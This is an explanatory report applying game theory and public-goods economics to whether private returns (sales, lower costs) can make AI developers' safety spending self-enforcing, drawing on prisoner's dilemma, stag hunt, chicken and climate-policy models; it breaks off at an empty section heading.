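# Can safety investments with private returns make AI developers' safety effort self-enforcing?

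## Why might AI developers spend too little on safety?

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models and offer them to users. They spend some of their money on safety, which includes testing new models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring for misuse after release. Most of this work is voluntary. A few jurisdictions have begun to require some of it by law, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts.

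Developers who set their own safety budgets may spend less than would be best for the public, and even for developers as a group. The usual explanation is that each developer pays for its own safety work while others share the benefits. This applies even to companies that want to be careful.

### Private costs, shared benefits

When a developer makes its model harder to misuse, it pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Some of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product, such as the would-be victims of a fraud. Some goes to rival developers, because one company's accident can damage trust in all of them. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives two precedents from other industries. Airlines as a group gain commercially from governments' detailed investigations of every incident. After the Three Mile Island accident, the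 nuclear power industry set up and funded its own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and isn't included in the price of the product. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives pollution as the standard negative example and research as a positive one. A factory owner who ignores the harm to the neighbours produces too much, and a firm does too little research if it ignores what others will learn from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that AI safety research has the same features, since a company pays the fixed costs up front and much of the knowledge spills over to others.

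The extreme case is a public good, where the provider cannot exclude anyone and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the benefits of AI safety are like this, so no single company can capture them all, even though each company pays for its own safety work. That encourages free riding, which means benefiting from others' effort without contributing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of security. A company benefits when its competitors improve their security, because the industry then has fewer weak points, but it would rather not pay for such improvements itself.

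Safety is seldom a pure public good, though. The developer that pays for a safety measure shares in the benefit, and sometimes gets something nobody else does. It helps to distinguish three quantities. The cost (c) is what a safety measure costs the developer taking it. The shared benefit (s) is what each developer gains from the measure, including the one taking it. The private return (r) is what only the developer taking the measure gains, such as extra sales or lower running costs.

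### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to take a safety measure. The measure costs 10 (in millions of dollars, say), gives each developer a shared benefit of 6, and brings no private return.

If both developers take the measure, each spends 10, receives 6 from its own effort and 6 from the other's, and ends with 2. If neither does, both end with 0. If only one does, it spends 10, receives 6 and ends with −4, while its rival receives 6 without spending anything. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

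| | B takes the measure | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the measure** | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| **A skips it** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to take the measure, A gets 2 by taking it too and 6 by skipping it. If A expects B to skip it, A loses 4 by taking it alone and gets 0 by skipping it. Skipping is better by 4 in both cases, because A would pay 10 for a measure that returns 6 to A and 6 to B. B reasons in the same way, so both skip the measure and get 0, although each would get 2 if both took it.

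A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, not cooperating is each player's dominant strategy, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts, and Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name. In the story, two prisoners are held in separate cells. Each gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept silent.

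A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Behaviour in such an outcome is self-enforcing, meaning that it needs no outside enforcer. In the table, the only Nash equilibrium is the cell where both developers skip the measure, so skipping it is self-enforcing. Taking the measure is not self-enforcing, even if both developers promise to do it, because either one would still gain 4 by breaking the promise alone.

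The problem gets worse with more developers. With five developers and the same numbers, each would get 20 if all took care (five benefits of 6, less the cost of 10), but any one of them could get 24 by neglecting safety while the others took care. The gain from doing so is still 4, but the loss to each developer if all neglect safety grows from 2 to 20. The table also omits harm to users and bystanders, which adds to the developers' own losses.

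### Existing rewards for safety and the effect of competition

Real companies already get some private return from safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, observes that firms in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for products they think are dangerous, and a bad accident harms a firm's reputation. Courts can make the firm pay damages, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market.

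Market pressure, liability and regulation all work less well for AI, in their view. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. Developers find the risks hard to measure and may be overconfident. Much of the harm falls on third parties: a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused, not the court that bought it. The damage from a very large disaster could exceed what any company or insurer can pay, so a company has reason to give that risk too little weight. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge that they may lack, and companies can move to another country.

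Competition then lowers the level of care these incentives would otherwise produce. Askell and colleagues assume that being first to market with a new kind of system brings a lasting advantage, through customers who find it hard to switch, or early access to scarce data, hardware and talent. Safety work takes time and money that could have gone into speed. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish further behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. The companies end up in much the same positions as if all had been careful, but with riskier systems. In the worst case, they cut so much that winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid this problem mostly because regulation and liability already make them bear the cost of unsafe products.

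The argument depends on certain conditions. Firms that enter a market late sometimes do better than the pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. In those cases, speed is worth less and developers are under less pressure to cut safety. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also assume, in a footnote, that safety work contributes less to development speed than the other things a company could spend on, though not that it contributes nothing. If a safety measure sped up development or improved the product as much as the alternatives do, competition would give developers no reason to cut it.

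Seven years later Bengio and colleagues describe much the same market failure. They point out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, such as sexual images made without consent, which harm the victims but not the developer. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. It is also unclear who is liable when a model causes harm, because responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build on its model and the users. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, which the simple table would not predict, but there is little evidence so far on how well these voluntary measures work in the long run.

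### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

Some writers reject the comparison, mainly because a developer would suffer from its own disaster along with everyone else. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Even if several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, it does not follow that hauling one in serves a city's own interest.

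*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts this into a model. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it either succeeds and wins a prize or loses control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both. Building while the other side pauses is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below a threshold:

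threshold = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of catastrophe)

The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, as the essay accepts. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds.

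Work on races between states reaches similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which the type of dilemma depends on whether the expected gain from rushing exceeds the shared risk that rushing creates.

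Suppose instead that the measure in the table still costs 10 but protects anyone only if both developers take it, because one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. The protection is worth 12 to each developer.

| | B takes the measure | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the measure** | 2, 2 | −10, 0 |
| **A skips it** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

Now A does best to take the measure if B takes it (2 against 0) and to skip it if B skips it (0 against −10). It is a Nash equilibrium for both to take the measure and also for both to skip it, and which one results depends on how much they trust each other. A should take the measure if it thinks there is at least a 5/6 chance that B will. In the original table, no amount of trust would be enough, because skipping was better for A by 4 even if A was certain that B would take the measure.

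The objection is persuasive for the gravest risks, which would harm the developer along with everybody else. It is much weaker for fraud, abusive images or biased decisions, which mostly harm people outside the company and leave it in business. The essay also considers a single all-or-nothing choice, whether to build superintelligence, while most safety spending consists of smaller decisions that each reduce risk a little. Both games probably describe part of what developers face. The prisoner's dilemma is the better test for a proposed remedy because it is harder to escape, and Askell and colleagues note that any change in payoffs or trust that solves it would also solve a stag hunt.

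### Two routes to self-enforcing safety

Developers can escape the dilemma if they face it repeatedly. They release models year after year, so a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to respond. John Nash noted in comments on a draft of Flood's report that cooperating until the other side cheats, and never again afterwards, is an equilibrium when nobody knows which round will be the last.

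In the first table, two careful developers each earn 2 in every round. One that cheats gets 6 once and 0 from then on, so it gains 4 now and gives up 2 in each later round. If there is always a two-thirds chance of another round, there will be two later rounds on average, and the gain and the loss cancel out. If the chance is higher, a developer can expect to lose more by cheating than it gains.

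This self-enforcement depends on rivals noticing when a company cheats, and outsiders often cannot tell how much care a company has taken. It also depends on future rounds in which cheating can be punished. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues add a difficulty specific to AI by treating the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) as a one-time event that ends the game. A developer that expects to reach it soon has little to fear from punishment afterwards.

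The other way out works in a single round. If a safety measure also brings a developer a large enough private return, through a better product or lower running costs, taking it is the developer's best choice whatever the rival does. The developer gets the return whether or not the rival is careful, so nobody has to watch for cheating or threaten to punish it. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group", from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it whether or not others contribute. They have powerful states in mind, but a developer whose safety work pays for itself would be in the same position. This report is about this route, which depends first on how large the return has to be.

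## How large must a private return be to make safety the dominant choice?

A safety measure is a developer's dominant choice when its private return is larger than its cost minus the developer's own share of the safety benefit. In the two-developer example above, the measure costs 10 and gives the developer that takes it a shared benefit of 6, so the private return must be more than 4. It must be larger still if a developer can gain on its rivals by neglecting safety.

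### The threshold

Suppose there are N developers, and k of developer A's rivals take the measure. If A skips it, A receives ks from the rivals' efforts. If A takes it, A receives (k + 1)s + r and pays c. Subtracting one from the other leaves

gain from taking the measure = s + r − c

The difference between A's two payoffs doesn't depend on k, so the rivals' choices affect how well A does but not which option is better for it. Taking the measure is therefore dominant whenever s + r > c, or equivalently r > c − s.

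If all N developers take the measure, each ends up with Ns + r − c instead of 0, so they all gain if Ns + r is greater than c. They face a prisoner's dilemma when this condition holds but each developer would still do better by not taking the measure.

| Size of the cost | Best for each developer alone | Best for the developers together |
|---|---|---|
| c is below s + r | Take the measure | Take the measure |
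| c is between s + r and Ns + r | Skip it | Take the measure |
| c is above Ns + r | Skip it | Skip it |

The next table lists A's results for three sizes of private return. There are again two developers, with c = 10 and s = 6.

| | r = 0 | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both take the measure** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Only B takes it** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Only A takes it** | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| **Neither takes it** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

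With a return of 3, A still does better by skipping the measure, getting 6 instead of 5 if B takes it and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. With a return of 5, A does better by taking the measure, getting 7 instead of 6 if B takes it and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. With a return of exactly 4, A is indifferent.

So a private return does not by itself make safety the dominant choice. A return of 3 raises what each developer would earn if both were careful from 2 to 5, but both still skip the measure and earn nothing. Evidence that a safety measure brings in some sales or saves some computing does not show that developers will adopt it, because adoption depends on how the return compares with the cost and the shared benefit.

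The return also doesn't have to cover the whole cost. Researchers use the term alignment tax for the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a model safe, net of what the safety work gives back. With a return of 5, the measure still carries a tax of 5, but A takes it because its own effort also brings it a shared benefit of 6. If the return is larger than the cost, the tax is negative and taking the measure is dominant for any positive s. Negative-tax measures are therefore the easiest to be confident about, because a developer can usually estimate its sales and computing bills better than its share of the benefit from avoiding an accident.

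The shared benefit, s, varies widely with the type of harm. It may be large for an accident that would bring new restrictions on the whole industry, and close to zero for fraud or abusive images. If s is 0.5 and the measure costs 10, the private return must be more than 9.5 to make safety the dominant choice. With two developers and a return below 9, the measure isn't worth taking even for the developers as a group. Their interests then conflict with the public's, and because they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, more trust between them would not help.

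The number of developers can also matter, though it does not appear in the condition s + r > c. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, distinguishes goods that people divide among themselves from goods that each can enjoy in full. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer 10 and prevents 12 in lost sales across the industry. Two equal developers save 6 each and need a private return above 4, but six equal developers save only 2 each and need a return above 8. If the measure prevents a disaster that would cost every developer 6, each benefits by 6 however many there are, and the threshold stays at 4.

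### The same condition in climate policy

Economists who study climate policy have worked with the same condition. Cutting carbon emissions benefits every country, but it also tends to clean the air in the country that does the cutting. Finus and Rübbelke (2008), in *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy*, model N countries that each either cut emissions or do not. Each cut gives every country a benefit b. The country making the cut pays c and also receives a private benefit, which they write as α times b. With γ standing for b ÷ c, a country gains by cutting emissions, whatever the others do, if

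γ(1 + α) > 1

Their b corresponds to s here, and their αb to r, so the left-hand side is (s + r) ÷ c and the condition is the same as the one derived above. In the example, γ is 0.6. A private return of 3 gives an α of 0.5 and a left-hand side of 0.9, which is too low. A return of 5 gives an α of 5/6 and a left-hand side of 1.1, which is high enough.

Finus and Rübbelke also give the range in which the prisoner's dilemma persists:

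1 ÷ (1 + α) > γ > 1 ÷ (N + α)

Above this range, every country cuts its emissions unprompted, and the Nash equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group. The paper sets this case aside because it studies agreements, and the countries would not need one.

Finus and Rübbelke cite a survey in which estimates of such private benefits for the United States ranged from 0.07 to 6.67 times the direct climate benefit. In the example with two AI developers, the private return has to be two-thirds of the shared benefit, so a range that wide would not settle whether safety is the dominant choice. The decision-maker must also be aware of the return. The 2013 version of the article, *Public Good Provision and Ancillary Benefits*, says that private benefits would raise countries' efforts if governments noticed them. A developer that has never measured how a safety investment affects its sales or costs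 will act as if r were zero.

### Privileged groups and selective incentives

The idea behind the threshold predates the climate literature and goes back to the "privileged group" in Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In the notation used here, such a group has at least one member for which s is greater than c even without a private return. The developer with the largest business has the most to lose from an industry-wide loss of trust, so it might pay for a safety measure that its smaller rivals would not. Olson saw a similar tendency in small groups and called it the exploitation of the great by the small.

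A group can become privileged simply because the danger is large. In a recent example from Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), two parties each decide whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it, and each process does the same expected damage to both parties. Holding back can be treated as the safety measure. A party that holds back gives up 1, and both parties avoid the expected damage from its process.

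If the expected damage is 1/4, both parties prefer that both go ahead. If it is 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by going ahead (3/4 is less than 1) but both lose if both do (twice 3/4 is more than 1). If it is 3/2, holding back is dominant even with no private return, because a party that starts the process hurts itself more than it gains. These values fall in the three ranges of the first table above, with r = 0.

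A private return is closer to another of Olson's ideas, the selective incentive, which is a reward or punishment that depends only on whether a member of the group contributes. Olson thought very large groups could not act without such incentives. One member's contribution makes no noticeable difference in a group that large, so s is practically zero and the incentive has to outweigh the member's whole share of the cost. There are few enough leading AI developers that each one's conduct affects the others, so a smaller incentive may be enough.

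Olson notes in a footnote that a privileged group could still fail, because every member might hold out in the hope that another will provide the collective good. He thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake. In the game above, a developer for which s + r exceeds c has no reason to hold out, because it gains by taking the measure even when others take it too. Holding out becomes tempting if being the only careless developer brings an extra advantage.

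### Adding competition

The analysis so far assumes that a developer that skips the measure saves its cost but takes no business from its rival. With competition, a developer may also gain an amount g by being careless while its rival is careful, for example by releasing a product earlier, and lose an amount d by being careful while its rival is careless. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust, a large gain if all cooperate, a large loss if none do, a small g ("low advantage") and a small d ("low exposure").

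If B takes the measure, A now gains s + r − c − g by taking it too. If B skips it, A gains s + r − c − d by taking it alone. Taking the measure is therefore dominant only if the private return, r, is greater than c − s plus the larger of g and d.

The return of 5 that removed the dilemma earlier left a margin (s + r − c) of only 1, so the dilemma comes back if g and d are both 2. A return of 9 makes the margin 5. The outcome then depends on g and d, as the following table of A's results shows.

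| g | d | If B takes the measure: A takes it / skips it | If B skips it: A takes it / skips it | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11 / 10 | 2 / 0 | Taking it is dominant |
| 3 | 8 | 11 / 9 | −3 / 0 | Stag hunt |
| 8 | 3 | 11 / 14 | 2 / 0 | Chicken |
| 8 | 8 | 11 / 14 | −3 / 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Game theorists call the game in the top row "harmony" or "no conflict". Both developers adopt the safety measure, and neither needs to know the other's plans.

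In the stag hunt, the margin is greater than g but less than d, so A's best choice is to match B's, and there are again two equilibria. With the numbers in the table, A should choose safety if the chance that B will choose it is above 60%.

In the game of chicken, the margin is greater than d but less than g. Each developer would rather be careful than have nobody be careful, but would prefer that the other do it. There are two equilibria in which one developer is careful and the other is not. The careful one gets 2 and the careless one gets 14, so each has a reason to wait for the other to be careful. If both wait, both get 0.

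If every customer that a careful developer loses goes to its careless rival, the rival's gain g equals the careful developer's loss d. The game is then either a prisoner's dilemma or one in which safety is dominant, unless the margin exactly equals both. A stag hunt requires the careful developer to lose more than the careless one gains, which could happen if falling behind also made it lose staff and investors. Chicken requires the careless developer to gain more than the careful one loses, which could happen if the careless developer mainly attracted new customers that the careful one would never have had.

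The same private return can therefore lead to four different outcomes, depending partly on outside conditions. Askell and colleagues expect a close race to raise g, because saving a little time may decide who is ahead. Liability and fines lower g. Customers who pay more for safe products reduce d, because a developer that is careful alone at least earns something extra.

### What a return below the threshold can do

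In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a private return below the threshold doesn't change either developer's choice. With a return of 3, both still skip the measure, as they do with no return. In a stag hunt or a game of chicken, even a small return can change a developer's choice, because that choice depends on how likely the developer thinks the other is to be careful.

*Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) works this out for a stag hunt between two countries. Cutting emissions costs a country C, and each country gains 2B only if both cut. A country should cut if it thinks the chance that the other will cut is greater than C ÷ 2B. A private benefit A, which a country receives for its own cut whatever the other does, lowers the required chance to (C − A) ÷ 2B.

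In the previous section's stag hunt, A needed at least a 5/6 chance (10 ÷ 12) that B would take the measure. A private return of 4 lowers that to 1/2, and a return of 7 lowers it to 1/4. Above 10, taking the measure is dominant because A gains from it whatever B does. The return must exceed the whole cost because the measure works only when both developers take it, so a developer acting alone gets no safety benefit.

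In chicken, by contrast, a developer is careful only if it thinks its rival probably won't be. In the example with g = 8 and d = 3, A should take the measure if the chance that B will is below 40%. Increasing the private return from 9 to 10 raises that limit to 60%. Pittel and Rübbelke (2007), in *Climate Policy and Ancillary Benefits*, treat climate negotiations as a game of chicken because a failure by both sides could end in catastrophe. They likewise find that a private benefit widens the range of beliefs under which a country should take part. Raising the benefit that all countries share has a less clear effect, because it also makes free riding more attractive.

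Returns below the threshold are therefore useful in some games because they make care more likely. They do not make care dominant, because a developer's best choice still depends on what it expects its rival to do.

### When protection depends on the rival's care

The threshold assumes that a safety measure is worth the same to a developer no matter how careful its rivals are. This is often untrue of protection against accidents, because a developer benefits less from a measure if a rival's carelessness could cause the same loss anyway.

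*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the problem with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that doesn't screen its own bags faces a probability p of a bomb in one of them, which would cause a loss L. Screening costs c and removes this risk, but not the risk from bags transferred from another airline, which would not be checked again. If the other airline doesn't screen, the probability of a bomb arriving that way is q.

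If the other airline screens its bags, the first airline avoids an expected loss of pL by screening too, so it should pay for screening if the cost c is less than pL. If the other airline does not screen, a transferred bomb would destroy the first airline's plane anyway in a fraction q of cases. The first airline's own screening helps only in the remaining cases, so its benefit falls to pL(1 − q).

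In this example, developers A and B replace the two airlines, with p = 0.2, L = 100, q = 0.3 and a protection cost of 16. Protection is worth 20 to A if B is protected, but only 14 if B is not. The table shows each developer's expected cost, with A's first, so lower is better.

| | B invests | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 16, 16 | 46, 20 |
| **A does not** | 20, 46 | 44, 44 |

If B invests, A should too, since its total cost is then 16 rather than 20. If B does not, A does slightly better by not investing, at 44 rather than 46. This is another stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does, which costs each developer 28 more. It arises without any competition for customers. Investing would be dominant if the investment cost less than 14. If it cost between 20 and 44, the developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

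A private return of more than 2 makes investing dominant here because it brings the net cost below 14. It may be enough for only one developer to receive it. Suppose A gets a private return of 3 and B gets none. A then invests whatever B does. Once A is protected, protection is worth 20 to B and costs 16, so B invests too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a return that reached only A would have changed A's choice but left B free riding. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives general conditions for such tipping, in which a change by some participants leads the others to change too.

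The result with many participants depends on how harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so a dangerous bag on one airline threatens only the airline it happens to reach. As the number of airlines grows, the expected loss that all the careless ones together impose on a careful one settles at (1 − e^−q)L, which is about 26 in this example. Screening is still worth nearly 15. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network. With n computers, of which only one is protected, its own protection is worth

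pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

which falls towards zero as n rises. Suppose p is again 0.2 and L is 100, but q is 0.1. Protection is worth 18 to an owner with one careless neighbour, about 13 with four and less than 3 with nineteen. If it costs 16, the first owner needs no private return, the second needs about 3 and the third more than 13.

AI developers are probably more like the computers when an accident at one would damage trust in all. Each careless rival then reduces the safety benefit a developer gets from its own care, and the private return has to make up the difference. Savings on running costs are well suited to this because they don't depend on whether a rival has an accident.

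Other people's care can make one's own less worthwhile. Kunreuther and Heal contrast their airline example with vaccination. A person has a strong reason to get vaccinated when nobody else has, but little reason when everyone else has, because they are then unlikely to catch the disease. Identical people therefore end up making different choices, as in the game of chicken. A safety measure could resemble vaccination if one developer's effort made the others' unnecessary, for instance by finding and publishing a fix that all could use.

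### When the private return depends on the rival's care

The private return can also depend on what a rival does. Suppose again that c = 10 and s = 6, with no g or d. A safer model might be worth more to its developer when rivals are also careful, because business customers are then more willing to trust AI with important work. If the return is 5 when both developers take the measure and 3 when only one does, A should take it if B does (a payoff of 7 rather than 6) but not alone (−1 rather than 0), so the game is a stag hunt. The return might instead come from customers who pick the safer of two products. If it is 5 for a developer that takes the measure alone and 3 for each developer when both do, A should take it only if B does not, and the game is chicken.

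Neither pattern makes safety dominant, because the return must exceed the threshold of 4 whatever the rival does, and in both patterns it does so only sometimes. An average return above 4 would not be enough, nor would a high return measured while rivals were careless.

*Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) gives the general theory of such goods, which economists call impure public goods. In its model, a person buys a product that yields both a private output for the buyer and a public output for everyone. The buyer keeps buying until the price equals what both outputs from one more unit are worth to the buyer. This is the same comparison as s + r against c, made for each additional unit of effort instead of for a single measure.

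In the standard theory of public goods, people contribute less when they expect others to contribute more. Cornes and Sandler show that this need not be so when contributing also produces a private output. Besides making a contributor better off overall, extra effort by others makes the public output more plentiful, so a further unit of it is worth less, which is a reason to cut back. But if the two outputs are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable, the extra effort also raises the value of the private output, which is a reason to contribute more. When this second effect is stronger, each party's effort rises with the other's.

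They compare the private output to establishing property rights, since it gives a contributor something that free riders cannot have. The private output can also weaken the usual link between group size and free riding. In some cases they describe, a larger group comes closer to the best level of effort than a smaller one, although in others it falls further behind.

Their evidence comes from military spending in NATO. Nuclear deterrence protected all the allies at once, and while the alliance relied on it, the theory predicted that each ally would spend less as the others spent more. NATO then adopted a doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973. Under this doctrine, a war in Europe would probably begin with conventional forces, so each European ally now needed troops to defend its own territory. Those troops and the shared nuclear deterrent also became more useful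 in combination. The theory therefore predicted that an ally's spending would fall less in response to the others' spending, or even rise with it. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested this prediction on nine allies and found strong support for it. The finding shows that private returns can weaken free riding in practice, but because the allies were states buying defence, it doesn't show how strongly AI developers would respond to such returns.

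## If safety pays, will developers do enough of it?

Developers will probably do too little safety work even if it pays. A private return leads a developer to do more, but gives it no reason to count the benefits to its rivals and the public. The dominance threshold suits a yes-or-no choice about a single measure with a fixed cost, but much safety work varies in amount. A developer can test a new model for two weeks or ten, and assign five people or fifty to monitoring.

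### The amount each developer chooses

Let x be a developer's safety effort, and suppose it costs x²/2. Each extra unit then costs more than the last, which is realistic if developers fix the easiest problems first. Each unit brings the developer a private return of r and gives every one of the N developers a shared benefit of s. The developer's payoff is

(r + s)x − x²/2 + s × (the other developers' total effort)

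The last term doesn't depend on x. An extra unit of effort adds r + s to the payoff and costs about x, so the developer stops when

x = r + s

If the developers could decide together, they would also count the benefit that each unit brings to the other N − 1 of them, and each would continue until

x = r + Ns

The table shows the result for five developers and a shared benefit of 2.

| Private return (r) | Each developer chooses | Best for the developers together | Shortfall |
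|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 8 |

The shortfall is (N − 1)s, which is what one unit of effort is worth to the other four developers. It doesn't depend on r, because a larger return raises the amount each developer does and the amount that would be best for them all equally. With a return of 10, the developers do 60% of the best amount, up from 38% with a return of 3. But the loss is the same in every row, since each developer would be better off by 32 if all of them did the best amount. They are still in a prisoner's dilemma over the last eight units of effort.

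The economist Bengt Holmstrom proved a related result about teams in 1982. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that if nobody can observe individual effort and the team divides exactly what it earns, there is generally no way to share the proceeds that leads members to put in the best amount of effort. To get that effort, the team may need monitoring, penalties or someone outside the sharing arrangement.

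The shortfall is smaller if part of the return is business taken from rival developers. Suppose this part is 4 out of a return of 10. A unit of effort is then worth only 16 to the developers as a group, and each chooses to do 12 units. Their shortfall falls to 4, but this doesn't help people outside the industry.

Suppose that each unit also prevents 20 of harm to the public, which no developer counts. The best amount rises to 33 with a return of 3 and to 40 with a return of 10, but developers still choose 5 and 12, so the gap widens from 8 to 28 in both cases. The loss from each developer's shortfall grows faster, from 32 to 392, because many of the neglected units would have prevented far more harm than they cost. If more capable models can do more harm, the gap will keep widening even as safety becomes more profitable.

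Unlike a better product, a subsidy or a fine moves money without making safety effort more valuable. It therefore raises how much effort developers make, but not the best amount. A subsidy of 28 per unit would close the gap in this example.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the speed of development. In its model, three developers race through the period in which AI first automates machine learning engineering and then surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them would wipe out what all three stand to gain, but each considers only its own potential loss from the risk its speed adds. In the main scenario, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served the three developers' own interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%, though even that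 rule ignores losses to everyone else. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Most of the difference comes from competition for commercial leadership, and the rest comes from the risk each developer imposes on the other two.

### Effort moves towards the measures that pay

Safety budgets cover many kinds of work, and only some of it brings a private return. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who have several tasks but whose pay depends on only some of them. For example, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Factory workers paid per item may likewise make more items of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines. For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that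 the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task always draws some attention away from the others.

The same thing can happen inside an AI developer. Engineers who work on a profitable safety feature cannot spend the same hours looking for rare dangers. Computing power is also limited. In Gan's model, serving customers, improving models and researching safety all use the same chips.

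Suppose a developer does an amount x of safety work that pays and an amount y that does not, at a total cost of

x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2

The last term makes each kind of work more expensive when the developer does more of the other. Both kinds bring the developer a shared benefit of 2 per unit, but only the first brings a private return.

| Private return on paying work | Paying work | Unpaid work | Total |
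|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With a return of 3, the developer does almost twice as much safety work as with no return, and could truthfully report the increase. But it has stopped doing the safety work that earns no return. If each unit of that work prevented 20 units of harm to the public, and the work that earns a return prevented none, the public would be worse off by about 27 units for each such developer.

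This result depends on the two kinds of work competing. Under the standard definitions, given in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. If the two kinds of work share no staff or computing, the last term disappears and unpaid work stays at 2 whatever the return. If they are complements, so that the last term is −xy/2, a return of 3 raises unpaid work from 4 to 6. For example, a monitoring system built for paying customers might also make it easier to study how models misbehave.

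Blomquist and colleagues count testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms as safety work that developers can clearly separate from improving a model's abilities. They regard reliability and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) as closely tied to those abilities. Developers are likely to find the second group more profitable, since it overlaps with work they would do to improve their products anyway. If the two groups are substitutes, effort would probably move from the first to the second.

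Holmstrom and Milgrom describe how an employer can protect a neglected task, either by rewarding it directly or by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. When an important task is hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonuses. They also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Their theory fits evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when some parts of the job are hard to measure.

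These remedies are only partly available here. The market rather than an employer sets the reward for a safer product, so nobody can simply reduce it. A developer can give its safety researchers a separate budget and computing resources that product teams cannot take. This stops managers from diverting those resources away from safety work that the market doesn't reward, but the company still decides how large the budget is.

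Outside pressure can also distort the choice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a company under pressure from regulators, employees or the public will choose the measures that satisfy those groups at the lowest cost, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Satisfying these groups can bring a private return in the form of a reputation for safety, which rewards work that outsiders can see.

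The same essay also gives a reason for more optimism. If a developer cares about risk but rivals force it to hurry, any improvement in its competitive position may lead it to spend more on safety, because further progress is then worth less to it. Profits from one safety measure could therefore pay for another. The effect is probably weaker in practice, since advances in capability spread to rivals. It also requires a developer that wants to do more unprofitable safety work than it can afford.

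### When safety scores measure general ability

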